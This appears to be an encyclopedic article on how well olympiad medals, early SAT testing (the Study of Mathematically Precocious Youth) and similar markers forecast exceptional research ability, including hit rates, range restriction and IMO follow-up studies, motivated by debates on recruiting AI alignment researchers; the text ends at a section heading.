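# Predicting exceptional research ability from olympiads, early testing and work trials

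## The question, and how to measure a forecast of rare success

Forecasting exceptional research ability means estimating, from signs in childhood or early in a career, who will later do research of the highest quality. Psychologists have followed children who scored high on mathematics tests into middle age. Economists have traced the careers of teenage olympiad medallists, and employers have compared results on short work tests with later job performance. Most of this work was meant for ordinary decisions, such as whom to admit, hire or support. More recently, some people who worry about advanced AI have taken an interest in it. They think too few sufficiently able people do alignment research, which is research on making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and they disagree about where to find more of them.

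### Recruiting people or creating them

One plan is to persuade exceptional people to change fields. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed an invitation-only fellowship that might pay $5 million for a year's work on alignment. Invitations would go to people such as winners of the Fields Medal, the leading prize in mathematics, or to anyone whom a panel of top alignment researchers would want on their "dream team". Colbourn also suggested considering the very top scorers in standardised tests, olympiad winners and the best-paid engineers. But winners of major prizes tend to be older, and Colbourn would rather recruit "the kinds of people who will go on to win such prizes" while they are still young, which requires forecasting who those people will be.

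Famous researchers sometimes change fields. In July 2026 the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, as the Canadian outlet BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). His mathematical ability was well established by then, but a funder who wants to find someone like him at age 22 needs a forecast.

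The rival plan is to create people more able than anyone alive today. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that aligning a superintelligence on the first critical try looks "far beyond what today's researchers can solve", but that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might manage it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* surveys the proposed methods, which include selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in the adult brain, and connecting brains to computers. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody can learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error if the first error is fatal, so the work depends on understanding and good ideas, which depend on brainpower. Benson-Tilsen accepts as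 valid the objection that some of these more able people would speed up dangerous AI instead, but replies that fixing a society that steers its cleverest people that way would also take more brainpower.

Both plans came up in a 2026 forum thread, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. Its opening post described mathematicians leaving for AI companies and urged readers to share the arguments about risk with them. Several people replied with alignment problems mathematicians could work on. Another replied that the people now working on alignment do not seem capable of progress, and that it would be better to augment human intelligence while halting research toward artificial general intelligence.

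People disagree about whether a funder can identify exceptional people before they are famous, and about whether even the best people alive would be good enough. Yudkowsky, whom Colbourn quotes, also doubts that "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields" would do good alignment work at all, since they made their names where feedback is quick and clear. Evidence about early signs of ability bears mainly on the first disagreement. If the signs are reliable, recruitment is much faster than embryo selection, because a person of 25 can start next month and a child born after embryo selection needs about two decades to grow up. If the signs are unreliable, a funder must pay many people for each one who turns out exceptional. That might still be worth the money, but it weakens the case for relying on recruitment alone.

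### Terms for judging a forecast

Suppose that 100,000 pupils sit a mathematics test at age 13, and that 100 of them later do exceptional research. The test score is a *marker*, meaning anything observed early and used to forecast later research. A medal or the result of a job trial could also be a marker. The later research is the *criterion*, the outcome that the marker is meant to predict. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group, before any selection, that reaches this outcome. Here it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

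Suppose a foundation picks the 500 highest scorers, and 20 of them turn out exceptional. The *hit rate* is the share of the foundation's picks who turn out exceptional, which is 20 of 500, or 4%. *Coverage* is the share of all the exceptional researchers whom the foundation picked, which is 20 of 100, or 20%. Statisticians call the hit rate "positive predictive value" and coverage "sensitivity", the terms Waller uses in the documentation of software for evaluating selection tests. A funder with money for ten fellows will care mostly about the hit rate, while a ministry that is afraid of wasting a country's talent will care more about coverage.

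*Lift* is the hit rate divided by the rate in a stated comparison group. Against all the pupils, the foundation's lift is 4% divided by 0.1%, which is 40. The same hit rate can give very different lifts depending on the comparison group. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, counted the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. They found that about one in 56 gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest between national teams of school pupils, had won one. Among undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities the rate was 0.0241%, or about one in 4,150, so the lift of a gold medal against that group is roughly 70. The lift is about 40 against undergraduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and only about 15 against Caltech alumni, who won prizes at a rate of one in 862.

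The choice of criterion also matters, because a marker can predict very well who will become a scientist but much less well who will become a great one. About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, while a major prize is far rarer even among graduates of the best universities.

Measuring a hit rate also means following everyone who had the marker forward, while measuring coverage means looking back at everyone who succeeded. Stories about prodigies do neither. Tsimerman won two IMO golds, the second with a perfect score, and Kumar Murty, who chaired Toronto's mathematics department when it hired him, recalls telling a dean that Tsimerman would be its first Fields medallist. The Fields Institute's *Cheers from down the hall* (2026) recounts this and contrasts Tsimerman with June Huh, another Fields medallist, whose unusual path would have been hard to spot at the start. These examples give us one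 hit and one miss, but we don't know from them how many other young mathematicians inspired the same prediction and did not fulfil it.

The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between marker and criterion, and it runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing the marker doesn't help predict the average outcome, and at 1, it predicts the outcome exactly. We can interpret the values in between using the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people spread around an average. With a validity coefficient of 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average on the marker are, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the outcome.

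### One calculation in full

This example tests how well a marker that correlates at 0.5 with an outcome predicts rare success. It assumes that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and defines success as reaching the top 1 in 1,000 on the outcome. The question is how likely a person exactly at the top 1 in 1,000 cutoff on the marker is to succeed.

In a normal distribution one person in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. That is the person's marker score, and it is also the height of the bar for success. The expected outcome is the correlation times the marker score:

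0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55 standard deviations above average.

This is good but not extraordinary, since about one person in 16 does better. Individuals scatter around that expectation, because the marker leaves out everything else that affects the outcome. The standard deviation of the scatter is the square root of 1 minus the squared correlation:

√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87.

To succeed, the person must beat the expectation by 1.55 standard deviations (3.09 − 1.55, calculated before rounding), which is 1.78 times the typical scatter. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is 3.7%.

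So the person's chance of success is 37 times the base rate, and the person still fails 26 times out of 27. A funder would have to back 19 such people to have an even chance of getting one success. The general formula, with *r* for the correlation, *x* for the marker score, *c* for the bar and Φ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point, is

chance of success = 1 − Φ[(*c* − *r* × *x*) / √(1 − *r*²)].

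Other correlations give these results for the same person:

| Correlation | Expected outcome (standard deviations) | Chance of success | Multiple of the base rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.2% | 12 | about 85 in 86 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 3.7% | 37 | about 26 in 27 |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 9.7% | 97 | about 9 in 10 |

Even if a measure taken in youth had a correlation of 0.7 with a career's work, which would be remarkable, nine out of ten such people would fall short of the bar.

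Gregory Lewis wrote about the same pattern in *Why the tails come apart* (2015). Height helps in basketball, and the average player in America's top professional league is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. Lewis explains this geometrically. Two correlated quantities plotted against each other form an ellipse, which has no sharp corner where both reach their maximum. The point with the highest value of one quantity therefore has less than the highest value of the other, which Lewis illustrates with the speeds of baseball pitches.

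Within the model, the top scorer is still the best choice, because the chance of success rises with every step up the marker. As Colbourn argues, somebody with a lower score is probably better than the top scorer, but the funder does not know who. The funder therefore cannot be confident in any single pick, including the top scorer.

The percentages above assume a bell curve, and that assumption matters most at the extremes, where there is the least data. Citations and prizes are far more skewed than a normal distribution. One can still rank people on them and map the ranks onto a bell curve, but the link between marker and outcome might be stronger or weaker at the very top than in the middle. The percentages are therefore a guide to the size of the effect, and replacing them would require real counts of who succeeded.

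### High lift with low coverage

A funder usually takes everyone above a cutoff, not just people exactly at it. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. Russell published tables for this case, which give the proportion of selected applicants who will succeed, based on the base rate, the share of applicants selected and the validity coefficient. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* restates the method in modern terms. The proportion is the share of people who clear both the marker's cutoff and the bar for success, divided by the share who clear the marker's cutoff.

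In a hypothetical population of one million with a correlation of 0.5, there are 1,000 successes to find. The funder can set the cutoff on the marker high or low.

| Cutoff on the marker | People above it | Successes among them | Hit rate | Lift over the population | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 54 | 5.4% | 54 | 5.4% |
| Top 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about 230 | 2.3% | 23 | 23% |
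| Top 1 in 10 | 100,000 | about 680 | 0.68% | 6.8 | 68% |

With the strictest cutoff, the funder does 54 times better than chance but still misses about 946 of the 1,000 people who will succeed. Each person below the cutoff has a small chance of success, but there are 999,000 of them, so most of the successes come from this group. Coverage equals lift over the population multiplied by the share of the population picked, so a lift of 54 applied to a thousandth of the population gives coverage of 5.4%. Loosening the cutoff finds more of the exceptional people but also picks many more who are not exceptional, so the funder has to trade lift for coverage with any given marker and needs a better marker to improve both.

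Olympiads are a very strict cutoff of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues found that former contestants in five international science olympiads had won 107 of 2,124 major prizes, or 5%. IMO contestants had won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. These shares are low partly because many of the winners were at school when the contests were small, and prizes come decades after medals. But the number of medals also limits the share, however good the contest is. The IMO awards about 50 golds a year, and the prizes went to about 150 people a year, so even if every gold medallist went on to win a prize, they would make up only around a third of the winners.

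### Choosing among people who already score high

A marker that distinguishes strong candidates from the general population may be of little use for ranking them. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, a person at the top 1 in 1,000 on the marker has a 90% chance of a better outcome than a person with an average score. But a person at the top 1 in 2,000 has only a 53% chance of a better outcome than a person at the top 1 in 1,000. Their scores differ by just a fifth of a standard deviation, and the combined effect of everything the marker leaves out typically differs by much more.

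*Range restriction* is the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people within a narrow range of the marker. Suppose a university admits only the top 1% on an entrance test, and a researcher then correlates scores with outcomes among its students. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.5, the researcher will find about 0.18, even though the relationship between scores and outcomes is unchanged. Psychologists have formulas for estimating the whole-population correlation from the restricted one, but they disagree about how far to trust them. If admission also depends on something besides the test, the correlation among admitted students can even be negative.

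Tests that are too easy cause a similar problem. If the most able pupils all get full marks, their scores cannot predict any differences between them. In *Intellectual Precocity*, the psychologists Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that people believe ability stops mattering above some threshold because studies have used tests with low ceilings, small samples, and outcomes too common to distinguish the best. They say that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%.

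A weak correlation inside a selected group is therefore compatible with large differences in the chance of rare success. In the same model, a person at the top 1 in 100 on the marker has a 1.3% chance of reaching the top 1 in 1,000 on the outcome. A person at the top 1 in 10,000 has a 7.8% chance, six times as high. A funder choosing between them would have good reason to prefer the second. But when applicants have nearly equal scores, the funder would learn more from a different marker than from examining the same one more closely.

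### Predicting success and causing it

Early success can correlate with later success for several reasons. Ability may produce both. Preparing for the early test may build skills that are useful later. Tsimerman, for example, spent five hours a day on olympiad problems after school, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The early success itself may also help, by giving a teenager confidence or a scholarship to a better university.

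One way to test the last possibility is to compare people who just reached a threshold with people who just missed it, since the two groups should be almost equal in ability. Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison at the IMO's medal thresholds in an earlier study and found that a higher medal did not make a contestant more likely to pursue a doctorate. This is evidence against the medal's colour as a cause, but years of training or simply reaching the contest could still matter, because contestants on both sides of a threshold had done both. By contrast, a study of Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools used the same method and found that an honourable mention raised the confidence of the winners and even of their schoolmates.

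The reason behind a correlation matters little to a funder who only wants to pick people, so long as the correlation persists. If a medal brings its winners opportunities, it is still a sound basis for a forecast while it continues to do so. The reason matters much more to a funder who runs a programme and wants to know whether it works. A fellowship that admits people who were going to do well anyway will have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. A list of successful alumni therefore cannot establish Lubinski and Benbow's causal claim that sufficiently intense educational programmes raise the chance that very able children will have exceptional careers.

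Causation matters even more to those who want to create more able people. A recruiter can use a test score that is merely correlated with research ability, but someone trying to raise scores needs a method that also improves research. Coaching may not do this, because a pupil who drills for a test can gain many points without becoming a better scientist.

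## Tests at age 13: the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began testing Californian schoolchildren for a study of high IQ, and he followed the 1,528 he selected into adulthood. Many did well, but the study is also famous for rejecting two boys who later won Nobel prizes in physics. One was Luis Alvarez. The other was William Shockley, who shared his prize for the transistor and whose IQ of 129 had fallen short of the cutoff. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) tells both stories.

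Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, agree that Terman screened the two boys and turned them away, but they deny that this discredits IQ tests. They estimate that Terman selected 0.9% of a pool of 168,000 candidates. If future laureates had been 20 times as common among his picks as in the whole pool, an excellent result for a childhood test, each boy would still have had only an 18% chance of selection (20 times 0.9%), and Terman would have had about one chance in three of selecting at least one of them. Warne and colleagues ran a simulation that also allowed for errors in the IQ scores. They concluded that Terman was always unlikely to find a future laureate, because the prize is so rare and the cutoff was so high, and that the changes needed to find one were impractical. They argue that forecasting eminence requires several measures, including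 some unrelated to intelligence.

### A test made for older students

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, suspected that Terman would have identified Shockley and Alvarez if he had used a reliable test of mathematical reasoning. In 1968 Stanley met Joseph Bates, a bored 12-year-old who had overtaken the adults in a university computing course and was teaching programming to graduate students. Stanley gave him the SAT, an American university admissions test for 16- to 18-year-olds. Bates scored well above the level that Johns Hopkins required, and the university enrolled him at 13.

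Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in September 1971. In March 1972 he gave the mathematics part of the SAT to 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 from the Baltimore area. Daniel Keating, then a doctoral student there, told Clynes the researchers were surprised that many of the children could solve kinds of problems they had never seen in class, and that many scored above the admission cutoffs of elite universities.

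*Above-level testing* means giving children a test made for older students, which avoids the low ceiling of ordinary school tests. In SMPY, children who scored in the top 3% on a routine school test could then take the SAT. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that their scores spread out just as high-school students' scores do. Few of the children had studied algebra, so the mathematics questions tested their reasoning more than their knowledge.

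Children with higher scores also learned faster in class. Those who scored at least 500 on either part of the test, which is scored from 200 to 800, could complete a full high-school course in a three-week summer programme. Those who scored 700 could cover at least twice as much in that time.

Stanley's team, and later Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, who took over the study, recruited four groups of children.

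| Cohort | People | Years tested | Age | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–1974 | 12–13 | 390 in mathematics or 370 in verbal reasoning (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–1979 | 12 | 500 in mathematics or 430 in verbal reasoning (top 1 in 200) |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–1983 | 12 | 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–1997 | 12–14 | A score in the top 3% on at least one part of an ordinary school test |

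The first cohort came mostly from around Baltimore, and the third from across the United States. A fifth cohort consists of doctoral students in science. The researchers planned to survey the children again at ages 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65.

### What the top 1 in 10,000 went on to do

In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues surveyed 380 members of the third cohort at an average age of 33.6. About 52% had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law, and half of those doctorates came from universities ranked in the American top ten. Of the 380, 14.5% held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults. Cohort members held tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities about as often as the doctoral students the team studied.

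Duke University's Talent Identification Program, which ran its own search, provides a second sample for checking this result. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) followed 259 of the program's participants who had also scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on the SAT's mathematical or verbal part by age 13. Lubinski and Benbow, two of the paper's authors, later compared the Duke results with those for 320 people from SMPY.

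| Outcome | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one grant from the National Science Foundation | 6% | 4% |

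The gap in doctorates between the two groups could easily be chance in samples of this size, but the gap in publications is much too large for that. The Duke participants published more, although they held fewer tenured posts. Both groups did many times better than the general population on every outcome with a known base rate. Forecasts for the Duke group based on the SMPY figures would have been somewhat too high for patents and tenure.

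The exact lift is less certain than the rates. If 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, the SMPY lift is 44. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review puts the base rate at "under 2%", and a rate close to 2% would cut the lift to about 22. Even a lift of 44, applied to one person in 10,000, accounts for only 0.44% of all doctorates, so more than 99% of the people who earn one would have missed this cutoff. About a quarter of SMPY's first two cohorts, drawn from the top 1%, earned doctorates. If everyone in the top 1% did so at that rate, they would account for between an eighth and a quarter of all doctorates. Claims that gifted children and successful adults barely overlap may therefore depend on how strict the cutoff is.

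### Does extra ability stop mattering?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and the writer Malcolm Gladwell did most to spread the theory that ability matters only up to a threshold. According to this theory, above an IQ of about 120, roughly the top tenth of the population, hours of concentrated practice count for much more than additional ability. If it were right, a funder could stop looking at test scores once a candidate was reasonably bright.

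SMPY avoids the low ceilings and small samples of earlier studies, and its participants have had decades to accomplish something. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by combined SAT score at age 13. More than 25 years later, they compared the quarters on doctorates, patents, scientific publications, literary publications and incomes in the national top 5%. The bottom quarter had done far better than the general population, and the top quarter had done much better than the bottom quarter.

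A second comparison, of 1,975 participants, used mathematics scores alone. Those in the top quarter of the top 1% had earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science by age 33 than those in the bottom quarter. They also held more patents and more tenured posts at the top 50 American universities. Lubinski and colleagues cite this result to dispute a 2005 claim by Muller and co-authors that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers have more successful scientific careers.

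Researchers usually express such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. For example, Lubinski and Benbow found that 30% of participants who scored at least 500 at age 12 earned a doctorate, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700. The odds are 0.43 in the first group and 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.3.

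This difference is real, but it leaves a lot of room for error in predicting which individuals will earn doctorates. If we pick one person at random from each group, only the higher scorer will have a doctorate in 35% of pairs, only the lower scorer in 15%, and both or neither in the remaining 50%.

Differences in university and degree do not seem to fully explain the gradient, although a high SAT score helps people get into good universities. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, studied 1,586 participants from the top 1%, grouped by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within every group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. According to Lubinski and Benbow's later review, the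 pattern also holds after controlling for the quality of the university.

Comparing people with the same degree probably makes the effect of ability look smaller than it is. Someone who earns a doctorate despite a lower score is likely to have other strengths that help with research, such as persistence. The gradient appeared anyway, so the link between early scores and later research is hard to explain by better degrees alone.

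I would not stretch this into a claim about great discoveries.

These comparisons show no plateau in the link between ability and earning a doctorate, getting a patent, publishing a paper or holding a tenured post. They do not establish whether ability keeps helping in the same way among people who transform a field.

### Spatial ability and interests

Mathematical and verbal scores don't measure spatial ability, the capacity to understand and remember how objects are arranged in space. In a spatial test, students might have to work out what shape appears when an object is cut at a certain angle, or where the water lies in a tilted bottle. In the late 1970s, SMPY gave spatial tests designed for high school seniors to 563 participants aged 13 who had scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT.

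*Creativity and Technical Innovation* (Kell, Lubinski and colleagues, 2013) reports what these people had produced more than 30 years later. By age 48, 160 of them, or 28%, had a patent or a refereed publication. Of these, 65 had published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 35 in biology or medicine, and 27 in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences. The other 33 had patents but no publications. The scientists had tended to be strong on all three abilities at 13. Patent holders had been better at spatial than verbal reasoning, and the reverse was true of people who published in the humanities and social sciences.

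The two SAT scores together explained 10.8% of the variation among the four kinds of accomplishment, and spatial ability explained another 7.6%, which left more than four-fifths unexplained. If the total of 18.4% is treated loosely as a squared correlation, the correlation is about 0.43. The analysis concerned which kind of work people produced, so a funder could not use it to judge whose work was best.

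Lubinski and Benbow reasonably consider the result noteworthy for a forecast over 35 years. Everyone in the sample had already scored in the top 0.5%, and such a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But a funder choosing among strong applicants also faces a narrow range, so the low figure is close to what that funder should expect.

Lubinski told ScienceBlog, in *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation especially in STEM fields*, that current searches for gifted children miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability. Adding a spatial test would find some future engineers and inventors whom searches based on mathematics and reading miss.

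Interests at 13 also help predict which field a person will enter. When researchers combined SAT scores with a questionnaire about values, they could better predict whether participants would take degrees in the humanities, science or something else. The same measures helped distinguish the fields in which people had become eminent 35 years later. By the 1950s, Terman had come to a similar view, that a high IQ supports almost any kind of achievement but does not show which kind a child will pursue.

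### Good careers and exceptional research

Most of the outcomes in these studies measure whether someone had a good career. A minor patent counts as much as a patent on the transistor. Lubinski and colleagues also used a broad measure of high achievement, which people could meet with a medical degree, an income of at least $100,000 or a tenure-track post at a top-50 university. About 43% of the top 1 in 10,000 met it. This result is very informative about their career prospects, but it gives little information about the quality of their research.

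Even the studies of eminence used a fairly low threshold. In one, researchers judged 12% of 677 SMPY participants to be eminent by age 50, and the eminent scientists included full professors at research-intensive universities. Lubinski and Benbow's list of the most unusual accomplishments among the 579 people in the two top cohorts includes 43 patents held by one person, more than ten cases argued before the US Supreme Court, 500 musical productions, and research grants worth millions of dollars, but no major scientific prize.

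The absence of prizes does not prove much, because the cohorts are small and their members were about 40 years old at the time. Caltech alumni won major prizes at a rate of one in 862 (see the previous section). At that rate, we would expect 0.37 winners among SMPY's 320 people, and the chance of seeing none would be about 69%. At the rate for olympiad gold medallists, one in 56, we would expect nearly six. A cohort of this size could therefore reveal a rate as high as the medallists', but it cannot distinguish a very good rate from an ordinary one.

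The mathematician Terence Tao, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the singer Lady Gaga all passed through the centre for talented youth that Stanley started at Johns Hopkins. Their success does not show that early tests predict exceptional research ability, because more than 200,000 American children were taking part in talent searches every year by 2006, and some of them were bound to become famous.

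The psychologist Jonathan Wai, who combined data from 11 studies, told Clynes that children in the top 1% "tend to become our eminent scientists and academics", as well as senators, chief executives and billionaires. This confuses the share of eminent people who were top scorers (coverage) with the share of top scorers who become eminent (the hit rate). Many people in those positions may have scored in the top 1% as children, but about 40,000 children in each American year group do so, and most of them cannot become senators or eminent scientists.

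Many of the most able participants never tried to become researchers. In their mid-thirties, 46% of the top 1 in 10,000 worked as scientists, engineers or university teachers, and others had gone into medicine, law or business. Lubinski and Benbow argue that society should count such choices as a contribution, not a loss of talent. That is fair, but a prediction that someone will become a researcher is still wrong if they become a surgeon. A funder can avoid many such errors by considering only people who already want to do research.

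Willingness to work also varied a great deal. Men in this group worked an average of 47.8 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and women worked an average of 46.3, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Douglas Detterman, who studies cognitive ability, told Clynes that researchers still do not know why some people at the high end do well and others do not.

More recent work has not settled how well these tests predict exceptional research. Vanderbilt University's page *David Lubinski* (2013, updated February 2026) lists a 2023 report on participants' careers, families and satisfaction with life at age 50, and a 2025 paper on how participants look back on their education. Mensa's *What Happens To Gifted Kids When They Grow Up?* summarises the 2025 paper, which is mainly about accelerated learning. The oldest participants are now about 65, and the bibliography *‘SMPY’ directory* lists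 a 2023 appeal by Lubinski for money to survey them at that age. A survey then would capture most of the major prizes they will ever win.

### Extra teaching, volunteers and missing answers

Stanley wanted to help gifted children as well as study them. SMPY helped participants find harder courses, enter university early and skip grades, so their later success reflects this help as well as their ability. Clynes reports that participants who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able participants who did not, and more than twice as likely to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. However, families and schools decided who skipped, and they may have chosen the most driven children.

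Older studies offer a rough check on how much the extra teaching mattered. Lubinski and colleagues give doctorate rates for three samples of children in the top 1%.

| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | about 1920 | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY's first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

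Stanley's programmes probably do not account for most of the men's success, because Project Talent tested students without teaching them and its men earned doctorates as often as SMPY's men. The comparison is inexact because careers changed between the 1960s and the 1990s. The hit rate of a test also depends on what the people who pass it are then allowed and encouraged to do. Women in all three samples had scored in the top 1%, but those in the SMPY sample were about five times as likely to earn a doctorate as those in the earlier two.

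SMPY's participants were also volunteers. A child had to do well on a school test, hear about the search and turn up for the SAT, and children from ambitious families were probably more likely to do all three. These children might have gone on to do better than others with equal scores, which would inflate the hit rates. Lubinski and Benbow's comparisons within the top 1% are less affected, because everyone in them had volunteered. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of the field, reports that findings within the top 1% hold in random samples.

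The tests also miss some able children because taking them is voluntary. Lubinski told Clynes that "we're missing a lot of the smartest kids in the country", and gifted programmes have mostly reached children from well-off families. Dona Matthews, a developmental psychologist, argues that one can learn practically nothing from a low score, because unfamiliarity with high-stakes tests or a different cultural background can lower it. She also worries that labelling children as gifted or not gifted undermines their motivation. Benbow agrees that schools should not use the tests to limit anyone's options, and wants them to use the scores to match teaching to the child.

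Missing answers are a smaller problem. People with disappointing careers may be less willing to fill in a survey about their achievements. At age 33, 380 of the original 501 people (76%) answered the survey. Lubinski and colleagues put the response rate above 80%, but they may have excluded people they could not reach. Even if none of the other 121 had a doctorate or a patent, about 40% of the whole cohort would have a doctorate and about 11% would have a patent, both far above the rates in the general population.

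### A check from a whole population

Most Finnish men take an ability test when they begin military service, so using its results avoids the problem of volunteers. Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the results to records of patents, incomes and education. They found that men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, partly because they obtained more education and partly for other reasons. Test scores mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer.

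The economists also compared brothers close in age, who grow up with much the same parents, money and schools. The brother with the higher score was still more likely to invent, so family advantages cannot explain the whole link between scores and inventing. Parents' income also mattered, but much less once the economists accounted for the parents' education and the son's score. The link between high scores and inventing was stronger among the sons of richer fathers, which suggests that some able boys from poorer homes could have become inventors but didn't.

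The Finnish study shows that the link between ability and invention also exists outside the group of American children whose parents entered them for a talent search. It cannot confirm SMPY's hit rates for 13-year-olds, because the Finnish men were young adults when they took the test and a patent is a fairly low bar.

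## What became of international olympiad medallists

International science olympiads measure something closer to expertise than SMPY's tests, which measured how well children could reason about mathematics they had mostly not studied. Olympiad contestants are near the end of school, have usually trained for the contest, and have qualified through national competitions that thousands of pupils enter. The organisers publish everyone's results, so economists have been able to look up what contestants did later, including those who did nothing notable.

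### How the mathematical olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959 with teams from Eastern Europe, and more than 100 countries now take part. Each country sends up to six pupils, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. American pupils who do well in the American Mathematics Competitions, which are free to enter, go on to an invitational examination. The best 500 then sit a national olympiad, and the organisers choose the team of six based on results there and at training camps.

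At the IMO, contestants work alone on three problems for four and a half hours, and on three more the next day. The problems come from geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, and none requires university mathematics. Each is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants receive medals, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, so about one contestant in 12 wins gold. The medal thresholds change every year, and in 2000 they were 30 points for gold, 21 for silver and 11 for bronze.

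The third and sixth problems are normally the hardest. In 1988, contestants had to prove in the sixth that if *a* and *b* are positive integers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², the quotient is a perfect square. When the organisers tried the problem out, none of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve it, and neither could four of Australia's leading number theorists in six hours, according to *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), a working paper later shortened for a journal. Eleven contestants then gave perfect solutions.

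### What an extra point predicts

The journal version of *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. It took doctorates from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public record of mathematicians and their advisers, and counts of papers and citations up to 2015 from the American Mathematical Society's database. About 22% of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, a third of them at one of ten leading departments. About 1% had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and 0.2%, or nine or ten people, had won a Fields Medal.

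Higher scores were associated with more of every outcome. The average score was 16, and each additional point predicted 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations, after adjusting for the contestant's country and year. The table gives the other outcomes. Its last two columns come from the working paper, which separates points on the four easier problems from points on the two hardest.

| Later outcome | Share of all contestants | Change per point | Per point on easier problems | Per point on hardest problems |
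|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage points | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 7% | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Talk at the International Congress | 0.9% | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

A contestant with 30 points was about 14 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than one with an average score. Points on the hardest problems predicted every outcome more strongly than points on other problems, probably because most of the strongest contestants solve the easier problems, so only the hard ones separate them. A point on a hard problem seems to predict a Fields Medal three times as strongly as a point on an easy one, but there are too few winners to estimate this ratio precisely.

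Scores alone accounted for about 8% of the variation in doctorates, papers and citations, which corresponds to a validity coefficient of about 0.28. The coefficient looks low for nine hours of difficult problems partly because of range restriction, since everyone in the sample had already made a national team.

High scorers produced more research partly because they were more likely to become mathematicians. But among the thousand or so contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, each additional point still predicted 2.4% more papers and 4% more citations. When Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who had competed in the same year and taken doctorates at the same university, each point still predicted 1.7% more papers and 2.8% more citations, so the score added information about later output beyond what doctoral admission gave.

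Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who posts online as vEnhance, discussed these graphs in *A few shockingly linear graphs* (2018). Chen noted that these contestants competed before the internet and online training sites changed how pupils prepare. The graphs might look different for people who competed after 2000, but Chen did not know whether the link would be stronger or weaker.

### The fifty-fold figure

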